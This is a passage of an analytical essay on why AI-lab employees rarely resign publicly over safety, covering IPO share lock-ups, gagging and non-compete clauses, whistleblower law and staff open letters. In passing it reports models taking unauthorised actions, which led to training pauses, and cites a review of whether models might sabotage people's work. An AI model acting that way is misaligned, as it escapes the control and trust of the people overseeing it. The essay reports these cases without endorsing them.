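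The donation scheme gives even unselfish people a reason to keep quiet, since a lower share price means less money for their chosen charities. But a critic who still owns shares is arguing against their own financial interest, which should make the criticism more believable.

### What the end of the lock-up could show

Palazzolo published *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day of the listing. The final prospectus lets holders sell in stages over the following year.

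| Date | Shares that holders may sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million held by directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees, excluding founders |
| 15 December to 2 February | About 1.3 billion more, in four stages |
| Two trading days after the results for 2026 | Another 1.7 billion |
| By 17 May 2027, or sooner after first-quarter results | The rest, for most holders |
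| By 18 November 2027, or sooner after third-quarter results | The rest, for the founders |

The first release was limited to 10 per cent of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Fore reports that employees other than the founders can sell another 35 per cent after the 2026 results. Most ordinary staff must also use trading plans set up in advance, with a 60-day wait before the first sale. Wealth advisers say that Anthropic employees are confident in the company but worry about price swings and want cash soon.

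If money keeps worried people at Anthropic, more of them should leave in the months after they can sell their shares, especially those who joined before 2024 and have vested most of their first grants. Newer staff will still have large unvested holdings, so a steady departure rate among them would not count against the equity explanation.

A general rise in departures after an IPO would not prove much either, because listings tend to increase departures anyway. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), the economist Shai Bernstein compared companies that completed an IPO with others that filed for one and then withdrew. He used Nasdaq movements during the offering period to separate the effect of listing from differences between the companies. Firms that went public lost skilled inventors but also attracted new ones.

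Public resignations alone will probably be too few to settle the question. With 5,300 employees and a yearly leaving rate of 4 to 11 per cent, Anthropic would lose about 210 to 580 people a year. If one in a hundred of them resigned publicly over safety, there would be one to three such resignations in six months. Doubling the leaving rate would raise that to two to six, but the ranges overlap, so the change could easily be missed. Employment records for the safety teams would show a change sooner.

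People who left before the IPO and have said nothing are a clearer test of whether shares keep critics quiet, because they have no job to protect and nothing left to vest. If several of them begin to criticise Anthropic in the summer of 2027, after selling their shares, money was probably part of why they had stayed quiet.

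## Contract terms and legal protection

Contract terms explain little of the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI had harsher terms and still saw more public safety resignations. The clauses Anthropic used until mid-2024 could have covered only a few dozen departing employees. Terms may matter more at Google DeepMind, where some London researchers must wait up to a year before joining a rival and one former engineer says she can never criticise Google.

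Non-disparagement clauses forbid criticism, even when it relies only on public facts. A confidentiality or non-disclosure agreement (NDA) protects a company's private information, so someone who has signed only an NDA can call a lab reckless but can't reveal the private test result that proves it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Most people signed, and anyone who refused risked losing vested shares, which often made up most of their pay. The separation letter gave people 60 days to sign a release of legal claims, but in at least two cases the full set of papers expired after seven days. After one former employee refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares but told him he could not take part in future company-run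 share sales, which might have been his only chance to sell.

OpenAI backed down within a week. Sam Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision, although he had signed the 2023 company documents that allowed it. According to NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI told former employees that it would never cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses. It also dropped them from its standard exit papers.

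OpenAI's release did not cover mutual non-disparagement agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the departing employee. This is presumably why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said that "a majority of past employees" had been released. One forum commenter guessed that most of the mutual agreements were with the people who left to found Anthropic. If so, some of Anthropic's leaders may still have to be careful what they say about OpenAI.

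OpenAI's known public resignations began in 2024, so its non-disparagement clause may have kept earlier ones quiet. Miles Brundage and Steven Adler both announced their exits after OpenAI had withdrawn the clause. But Jan Leike criticised the company days before the withdrawal, and Daniel Kokotajlo had left without agreeing to the clause. The Superalignment team also broke up in the month of the withdrawal, which gave people more to complain about just as they became freer to speak. The timing is consistent with the clause having suppressed criticism, but it doesn't show how strong the effect was.

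The confidentiality agreements remained. When current and former employees published their open letter that June, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that it came with few specific allegations. Kokotajlo made only one, that some colleagues believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the agreements stopped the group from saying more. Confidentiality can therefore weaken a public resignation without preventing it, because a general warning is easier to dismiss than a documented failure.

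### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had used similar clauses, on a smaller scale and with less pressure. In mid-2024, Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that he knew from private information that the company had asked at least some employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to him, and *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* preserves much of the exchange. Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed that McCandlish's reply was the company's official position.

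McCandlish said that Anthropic had put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said that using the terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed such terms could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

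McCandlish also said that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal that they had signed. Habryka called this "a straightforward lie". Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had left Anthropic in mid-2022, said his own agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention its existence or terms. McCandlish then replied that the company was not claiming that it had never offered a confidential agreement. Nanda did not know of anyone else who had signed one, and he thought McCandlish might not have known about his. He also didn't think Anthropic had acted that badly.

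Because the exception covered only safety, a former employee who wanted to criticise Anthropic's business practices, for example, could not be sure that the company would allow it. Nanda asked about this, and Anthropic released him from his whole agreement, but he said its position on other people remained unclear. The company also said it would keep honouring its own obligations under mutual agreements.

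### Why severance terms miss most resignations

In a severance agreement, the company pays money it doesn't otherwise owe, and the departing employee gives up legal claims and often the right to criticise the company. Companies usually offer these agreements to people they dismiss or lay off, who might sue or complain about their treatment. Someone who resigns has normally already earned their salary and vested shares, so they lose nothing by refusing to sign. OpenAI's terms were unusual because they required people to sign to keep shares they already owned, which put pressure on those who resigned too.

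Ivan Vendrov, who resigned from Anthropic in 2023, said the company had not offered him a non-disparagement agreement, though separate confidentiality agreements limit what he can say about it. Severance terms therefore mostly affect people whose departures would not count as public safety resignations anyway. They can still silence a worried employee whom the company pays to leave, and the public would probably never learn of it.

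Anthropic could have silenced only a small number of people this way. Its staff had worked roughly 400 employee-years by mid-2024. If 4 to 11 per cent left each year, 16 to 44 people had left by then. Even if all of them had signed, and one in a hundred would otherwise have resigned publicly over safety, the clauses would have prevented less than half a public resignation on average. One in a hundred may be too low, because Anthropic's early staff were unusually worried about AI. At five in a hundred, the clauses would have prevented about one or two.

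Most departures from Anthropic came later, under looser terms. In October 2024 the company promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that any non-disparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose the clause. This protects them less than a signed release would, because Anthropic can rewrite the policy, as it did when it dropped the pledge to pause. Ordinary confidentiality duties still apply at all three labs.

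### A year's wait at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind was using non-compete clauses to keep researchers from joining rivals. According to TechSpot, the clauses usually last six months for people working on major projects such as Gemini and a year for senior researchers. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, had already complained publicly about the clauses. *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*, published by Tom's Hardware, quotes his advice to researchers: "don't sign these contracts." Google said it used non-competes selectively.

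Some people spend the time on garden leave, which means they remain employed on full pay but do no work. They still owe the employer loyalty and must follow its rules, so attacking it publicly could cost them their remaining salary. A non-compete in the strict sense starts only after the job ends, and British employers don't have to pay for it. It restricts where people work but not what they say.

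English courts will enforce a non-compete only if the employer can show that it is reasonable, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). They would uphold a clause longer than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances. But people often obey clauses that a court might reject, because the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs. California bans non-competes, so a DeepMind researcher there can join Anthropic immediately after resigning.

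Having to wait before joining a competitor can reduce the attention a researcher's resignation gets, even if the researcher is free to speak. Leike's immediate move to Anthropic reinforced his criticism of OpenAI. A researcher who had to wait a year would make the same move long after the dispute, when the models in question were out of date and reporters had lost interest. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes a former DeepMind employee as saying of the wait, "That's forever in AI." A departing researcher may also avoid public criticism because their next employer doesn't want a row with Google.

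Waiting permanently reduces the number of public exits only if some would-be critics give up in the meantime. Otherwise, the exits just become public later. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a would-be critic has a 5 per cent chance of deciding not to speak in each month of waiting. After six months 74 per cent would still speak (0.95⁶), and after a year 54 per cent (0.95¹²), so a year's wait could silence nearly half of the critics without any gagging clause.

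This explanation has limits. A non-compete doesn't stop anyone from joining a nonprofit, as Josh Engels did, or from leaving AI. It also doesn't keep people from rivals for long, since most recent leavers joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to figures in Fortune (2026). The people who resigned over the Pentagon deal in 2026 spoke out within months of it.

The clauses may not last. In October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on non-competes and said that some companies had gone "too far" (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). A month earlier, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff had published an open letter, signed by 20 founders, against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. The autumn Budget did little to clarify the plan, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment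 Law Priorities*.

Banning only non-competes could make it harder for departing researchers to speak publicly. *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) argues that firms would use more garden leave instead. Researchers would then still be employees while they waited to change jobs, and could lose their salary for speaking, whereas under a non-compete they would have been free to talk.

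### What DeepMind staff may say

Little is publicly known about DeepMind's non-disparagement terms beyond what Sofia Liguori told the BBC about hers. Google has not published the clause. Outsiders don't know whether it appears in everyone's employment contract or only in some exit agreements, whether it makes an exception for safety, or whether Google has ever enforced it.

A clause like this in an employment contract binds everyone who accepts the job, including people who later resign without taking any money. Anthropic has admitted using such terms in some contracts outside the United States, which suggests they are not unique to Google. If DeepMind's London contracts routinely contain them, they could have kept far more resignations quiet than Anthropic's severance terms did. That would help explain why DeepMind had so few public exits before 2026, but the evidence is mostly one person's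 description of her contract.

### Reporting channels inside the labs

Employees who don't want to go public can use a company's internal reporting channel. Anthropic set up an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee said in 2024 that reports went through an outside platform, which people could use from a personal device even after leaving the company. Reports went first to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was McCandlish at the time, or else to the board through Daniela Amodei. Critics pointed out that someone with a complaint about Dario Amodei might not want to send it to his sister, and the employee agreed to suggest another route. The line's usefulness also depends on what the policy requires. Since February 2026, for example, a failure to pause has no longer counted as a breach.

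OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy offers a hotline and confirms that employees can go to government agencies. Google's company-wide code of conduct provides a helpline and bans retaliation, but Google did not write it with AI catastrophes in mind. These channels may prevent some resignations if managers act on the reports, but they don't protect people who publish their reasons for leaving.

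### SB 53 and British law

The law offered AI employees little specific protection in 2024. General laws already protected people who reported crimes, but they left a gap for reports of dangerous yet legal conduct. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) therefore overstated the problem when it claimed that AI employees had no whistleblower protections at all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) added that protections tend to be stronger in the public sector, while private companies build most of the large models.

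California partly closed the gap in whistleblower protection with SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026. Britain relies on its general whistleblowing law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998.

| | SB 53 | British law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Nearly all workers |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety, environmental damage and cover-ups |
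| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate | The employer, a lawyer or a regulator, and the press under stricter conditions |
| Effect on contracts | Forbids terms that block these reports | Voids terms that block protected disclosures |

SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the law would not have covered most of the public resignations of 2026. It doesn't protect statements to the press or on social media. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training methods, might not have counted as a covered employee even if he had gone to the attorney general. The law's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, and it excludes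 lawful activity by the federal government. An employee who objected to a lawful Pentagon contract would therefore get little help from the law.

British law is broader in most respects. It can protect a worker who goes to the press if they reasonably believe the information is substantially true, aren't acting for personal gain and have, for example, already told their employer. It also covers dangers abroad, which could help staff who object to military uses of their work. But the worker has to disclose information, so a resignation letter that contains only opinions might not qualify. The danger must also be happening or likely, and tribunals have read "likely" as more probable than not. Someone in London who shared Evan Hubinger's view that the risk of extinction is above one in ten might fail that test even if the view was reasonable.

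Both laws are mainly meant to protect people from retaliation by their employer. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends going further, with a ban on retaliation modelled on American financial law and rewards for people who report wrongdoing. These measures would help people who want to report a danger and keep their jobs. Someone who has already resigned is more likely to worry about a lawsuit and would benefit more from a clear right to speak in public.

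### How much such clauses silence people

The best outside evidence comes from ordinary American workplaces. After #MeToo, California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work, which took effect between January 2019 and January 2020. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, tested whether workers then became more critical of their employers on Glassdoor, where people review their jobs anonymously. The study counts non-disparagement terms as NDAs because contracts often combine the two.

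These states also passed other laws against harassment that may have changed workplaces, so the economists used a triple-differences design. They measured how ratings changed when an NDA law took effect, compared that change between industries where NDAs are common and those where they are rarer, and then compared this difference with the same difference in states without such a law. A survey of 33,000 workers provided the share with NDAs in each industry, from 41 per cent in construction to 70 per cent in professional and technical services.

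Their main estimate used about 3.7 million reviews. It implies that ratings would fall by 0.27 stars in an industry where everyone had an NDA. At the average coverage of about 60 per cent, the fall is 0.16 stars, or just under 5 per cent of the mean rating of 3.48. Other measures changed in the same direction:

| Outcome in an industry with average NDA use | Change after the laws |
|---|---|
| One-star reviews | Up 16% |
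| Five-star reviews | Down 14.5% |
| Length of the section on a job's drawbacks | Up 8% |
| Reviews that mention harassment or bullying | Up 22% |
| Reviewers who hide part of their identity | Down 20% |

The section on a job's good points did not get longer, which suggests that people were sharing more criticism, not just writing more. The final version of the study, published in 2026, found slightly larger effects, with ratings falling by about 6 per cent and mentions of harassment rising by 24 per cent, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). The legal change may not account for all of this, because the earlier version attributed 20 to 30 per cent of the effect on ratings to news coverage of NDAs.

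These results allow a rough estimate of how many critics such clauses silence. The share of one-star reviews rose by 2.3 percentage points, from 14.3 per cent. If workers with NDAs, about 60 per cent of the total, wrote all the extra one-star reviews, the one-star share of their own reviews rose by 3.9 points, to 18.2 per cent. That would mean the clauses had been preventing about one in five of their one-star reviews (3.9 out of 18.2).

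An effect of that size could not explain the gap between the labs, because it would reduce five public resignations to four, not one. But the effect on AI researchers could be larger. The state laws lifted the ban only on discussing unlawful conduct, and most complaints about AI risk concern legal conduct. Glassdoor's reviewers were also anonymous, whereas a company can identify and sue someone who resigns publicly. *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Hostead, Huang and Pinto, 2025), a study of how employees' information reaches investors through the business press, found that the clauses can obstruct reporters too.

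When the laws reduced the risk of speaking, fewer reviewers hid details such as their job title. Restrictive terms therefore seem to keep some critics quiet and lead others to speak anonymously, and a count of public safety resignations misses both groups.

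## Dissent by employees who stayed

Dissent has not replaced resignation at either lab. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for a way to slow automated AI development, and all six of the named people who have resigned publicly since then had signed it. Those six include four of Google's 191 signatories but only one of Anthropic's 533. Google's managers had refused most of what their staff asked for, while Anthropic's leaders largely agreed with their staff about the danger. That agreement probably helps keep worried employees at Anthropic, though there is little sign that their dissent has changed what the company builds.

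### The collective letters

| Date | Demand | Signatories | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind should drop its military contracts | About 200 DeepMind staff | Google removed its pledge not to build weapons in February 2025 |
| June 2024 | AI companies should let staff warn the public about risks | 13, of whom 11 were current or former OpenAI staff | OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns later that year |
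| February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons | More than 450, almost 400 of them from Google | Both companies signed deals with the Pentagon |
| April 2026 | Google should refuse classified military work | More than 600 Google staff | Google signed |
| July 2026 | The US government should help develop ways to pace automated AI development | More than 1,300, mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter |
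| November 2026 | Google should remove a lifetime ban on criticism from DeepMind contracts | Not reported | Google removed it from new contracts but not from existing ones |

The June 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked companies to commit not to forbid criticism, to support open criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and outside experts. It also asked them not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for debate and already had an anonymous hotline. Anthropic had started removing non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements three days before the letter appeared.

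Only five of the 13 signatories still worked at a frontier lab. Four were at OpenAI and signed anonymously. The fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed by name and was still at Google two years later. Two of the former OpenAI employees who signed, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, have the same names as Anthropic employees on the July 2026 list. If they are the same people, two of OpenAI's public critics later joined Anthropic.

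Far more people signed the 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which was much less confrontational. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow AI development across the whole frontier. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask any company to slow down now.

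Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, so this was hardly a revolt against management. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement", Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply.

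Some signatories' personal comments went further than the letter. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Many signed anonymously even though their employers supported the letter. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the day it appeared, when 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous.

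Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly in response to the letter, while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. But by 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

### Military contracts at Google DeepMind

Google's staff had won a similar dispute in 2018, when about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several resigned, and Google gave up the project, according to IBTimes UK. Google then publicly promised not to build weapons or surveillance technology.

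The DeepMind letter of May 2024 was an attempt to hold the company to that position. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* puts the letter's 200 signatories at about 5 per cent of the lab's staff, which implies a workforce of about 4,000. DeepMind would have needed about 8,000 employees in 2026 for its rate of public resignations per employee to match Anthropic's. If the whole lab grew by the 27 per cent a year that Zeki found in its technical roles, it would have had only about 6,500 by then, so its rate was probably higher than Anthropic's.

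In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept military terms that Anthropic had refused. Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with a joint letter supporting Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). The letter had more than 200 signatures when Axios reported on it and more than 450 when Engadget did.

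The joint front failed, as OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to terms similar to those Anthropic had turned down, according to Fortune (2026). In April more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to keep the company's models out of classified work altogether. Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) noted that Google had proposed conditions like Anthropic's, but the signatories did not think conditions would be enough once the work was secret. Google signed the Pentagon deal anyway. Sofia Liguori, who was still at DeepMind then, said managers had answered staff concerns by encouraging people to trust the leadership.

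In May, DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite as representatives of about 1,000 people. Fortune (2026) reported that they gave Google ten working days to agree or accept mediated talks, and that they also wanted it to restore the 2018 promise. DeepMind replied that it valued "constructive dialogue" and that the request was at a very early stage.

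The talks that followed went badly, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union complained that management had sent the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) repeats both statements from WIRED.

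By 1 December, organisers expected a vote soon, and Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote that the union would represent 1,200 staff. A simple majority of those voting would be enough, so the union could win with just over 300 votes if half the staff voted. The organisers want staff to have the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, such as work on technology that lets armies automate killing. Winning the ballot would not secure that right, because British law would then oblige the employer to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agreed to include more.

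A union drive gives people a reason to postpone resigning, since only employees can vote. A right to refuse military projects would also remove one of the main reasons for leaving DeepMind in 2026. Someone worried about superintelligence would gain much less from that right, because colleagues could still build a model that person refused to work on.

DeepMind staff have had more success in pressing for their own freedom to speak. Many had to sign a lifetime ban on criticism like the one Liguori described to the BBC as a condition of their job. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, relays a Washington Post report that dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Google said it had no plans to enforce the clause against people who leave, according to The A.V. Club's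 *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. One employee thought an unenforceable clause could only be there "to basically intimidate people". These reports make it more likely that contract terms discouraged some people who left DeepMind before 2026 from speaking out. Google's response also shows that it will give way to its staff when it has little to lose.

### Anthropic's internal channels

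Anthropic's staff had no reason to write a letter about the Pentagon, because their company had already refused the terms Google's staff were protesting. Most of their known disagreements with management have taken place inside the company.

Anthropic's formal channel is an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic promised to protect people who use the line from retaliation and to send complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board. Outsiders can't tell how often staff use the line or whether a report has ever changed a decision. Because the line is meant for breaches, employees who think the policy is too weak have to raise that elsewhere.

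Staff accounts, including those of Drake Thomas and Ivan Vendrov, suggest that employees have plenty of room for such arguments. Evan Hubinger's job is a kind of approved dissent, since his team tries to find flaws in Anthropic's case that its models are safe. In October 2025, the company published the team's review of a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work.

These accounts come mostly from people who stayed or who thought well of their colleagues. The former employees who criticised the company's culture to Nolan in November 2026 did so anonymously, so well-known researchers may find it easier than others to disagree openly.

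### Class E shares

Employees have also had a formal vote since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. The company created Class E shares for all employees except its co-founders. Anthropic says these shares carry a vote "only on certain limited matters" and no economic rights, so holders receive no dividends and have no claim on the company's assets.

The vote has little effect on most questions because the holders of other share classes already decide them. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the investing public shares the remaining 49.9 per cent. Another single share, Class T, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board. The Trust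 is a group of outsiders with no financial stake, whose job is to keep Anthropic to its public mission.

Employees seem to matter most when the founders and the Trust disagree. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. If the founders cannot do so alone, employees could protect the trustees by withholding their votes. But they could not use this power to make the founders more cautious, and employees who cared mainly about the share price might help remove a check on the company.

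Class E shares didn't exist before November 2026, so they can't explain why so few people had resigned publicly from Anthropic by then. They could reduce future resignations if employees come to see the vote as a way to defend the mission and would lose it by leaving.

### Hubinger and Marks

The frankest public dissent at Anthropic followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a fuller version of his statement, in which he also said he believed that Anthropic was "trying its best".

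Samuel Marks, who stressed that he was not speaking for Anthropic, was more critical of the industry. He wrote that companies keep building AI because they face commercial pressure and fear less responsible competitors. He said researchers cannot yet align AI systems reliably and have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Hubinger and Marks both agreed with Coxon about the danger, but neither concluded that people should leave. Coxon had asked researchers at the labs to consider whether to quietly carry on working or to call for different conditions. The two men described the danger in public and kept working, which was not quite what he meant by either option.

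Their posts are good evidence that Anthropic tolerates bad news from senior staff. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, reported that the company was about to ask investors for money and that hundreds of people in the industry were discussing Coxon's warning. One of them, the investor Azeem Azhar, said the real test would be whether the risk appeared in the prospectus.

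Anthropic's prospectus does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The posts may not have influenced this wording, because the company had already filed a confidential draft in June. Mowshowitz, who read the public version closely, thought it played down the danger and treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering.

### Does speaking up keep people from leaving?

Signing the July letter is a rough sign of concern about AI risk, so the signatures can be used to compare the labs. The next table uses the first day's list of signatories and the named public resignations since then, under the broad definition.

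| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Public resignations among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 191 | 4 (Josh Engels, Bilal Chughtai, Andreas Kirsch, Sofia Liguori) | 2.1% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 1 (David Robinson) | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 1 (Jacob Coxon) | 0.2% |

For individuals, speaking up comes before leaving more often than it replaces leaving. Even if half of all safety-minded staff at these companies had signed, the chance that all six leavers would be signatories is 0.5⁶, or less than 2 per cent, if signing and leaving are unrelated. People who sign letters are probably more worried than those who don't, so this doesn't show that signing makes anyone leave. But a signature is weak evidence that someone has chosen to complain instead of leaving.

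Google's higher share is unlikely to be due to chance. If all the signatories had been equally likely to resign publicly, at least four of the six would have come from Google only about 1 per cent of the time. On the strict definition, though, Google had two of the four cases, which would happen by chance about 15 per cent of the time. Two of the four who left Google shared a grievance about military work, so their decisions were not fully independent.

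Anthropic's share is harder to interpret because the company's chief executive had signed. People with only mild concerns therefore had little reason not to sign, so Anthropic's 533 signatories may be less worried on average than Google's 191.

One explanation for the difference is that staff who can speak openly have less reason to leave, though by Hirschman's reasoning they must also expect someone to listen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a DeepMind employee initially thinks managers are equally likely to be responsive or unresponsive. Responsive managers grant half of all requests, and unresponsive ones grant a tenth. After one refusal, the employee would put the chance that managers are responsive at 36 per cent, and after three, at about 15 per cent. DeepMind's staff had three such refusals on military work between May 2024 and April 2026, and the resignations began in July 2026.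 Alex Turner, who had campaigned inside Google against the Pentagon deal, was the first to leave. DeepMind may therefore have had few resignations before 2026 partly because some staff still hoped to persuade the company.

OpenAI's record also suggests that permission to complain is not enough to prevent resignations. Daniel Kokotajlo found its leaders happy to listen and agree, but left because nothing changed. The staff who remained seemed afraid to speak in 2024, when all four who signed the June letter did so anonymously. By July 2026 many signed openly, with the company's approval, and OpenAI has since lost about the same small share of its signatories as Anthropic. This is consistent with openness reducing resignations, but many of OpenAI's most worried researchers had already left, some of them for Anthropic, which would also lower the share OpenAI lost.

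The less flattering explanation is that tolerating dissent relieves the pressure to resign but changes little. Someone who has said publicly that their employer has no plan for superintelligence may feel that they have done their duty, and the company gains a reputation for honesty while giving up little. Anthropic's position on slowing down gives this view some support. Its leaders signed the July letter, but by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down alone, and its business plan depends on AI that improves AI. Its staff had asked governments to find a way to slow that process.

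The letter's signatories had written that no company could easily slow down by itself, so a company that rejects a unilateral pause but supports a coordinated one is doing roughly what they asked. It would be unfair to say that Anthropic ignored them, though they had asked very little of Anthropic itself.

Both explanations predict few resignations at Anthropic, so counting exits can't show which is right. The best test would be the company clearly refusing something that many employees care about. If they stay because they expect the company to listen, some should leave soon afterwards, as people did at DeepMind. If speaking out itself relieves them, most would stay regardless. Anthropic's decision to end its promise to pause looks like such a refusal, and it led to no known public resignations, but too many staff agreed with the change for it to be a fair test.

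To show what dissent has achieved, Anthropic could also publish the number of reports its staff make each year and describe any model releases it delayed or changed because of them. A delay that cost the company money would be much stronger evidence than another statement of shared concern.

Outsiders could also follow the people who signed in July. If about a quarter of Anthropic's signatories were anonymous, as on the whole list, about 400 gave their names. At the company's usual leaving rate of 4 to 11 per cent, 16 to 45 of them would leave within a year. Researchers could compare them with colleagues in the same teams who did not sign. The signatories were probably more worried to begin with, so if they left no faster than the others, that would be decent evidence that speaking up helps keep people. It would not show whether anyone had acted on what the signatories said.

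## What the people who did resign said

Mrinank Sharma, Alex Turner and Jacob Coxon all left in 2026 and publicly explained why, and their reasons have little in common. Turner left Google DeepMind because Google signed a contract he had spent months trying to prevent. Coxon left Anthropic because of what he thought competition would push it to do, though he had not seen it compromise on safety. Sharma's farewell letter to Anthropic contained little protest. Like anyone who resigns publicly, the three were by definition neither kept in their jobs by money nor silenced by a contract.

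### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Sharma wrote warmly about Anthropic in much of the letter. He said he had achieved what he hoped to there and was proud of his work, Global News reported. That work included efforts at internal transparency and a final project on how AI assistants could "make us less human or distort our humanity", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*.

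Sharma's criticism of Anthropic is in his remark about how hard it is to let values govern actions. In the next sentence, which PC Gamer quotes, he wrote that he had seen this in himself, in wider society and at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The published extracts don't identify a manager who gave in to the pressure, or a decision or model where this happened.

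Some coverage made Sharma's remark sound more like an accusation. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported it as a statement about pressure on the safety team and left out what he had said about himself and society. PC Gamer read it as a hint that Anthropic might be departing from its principles to compete, which is a possible interpretation but not something Sharma wrote.

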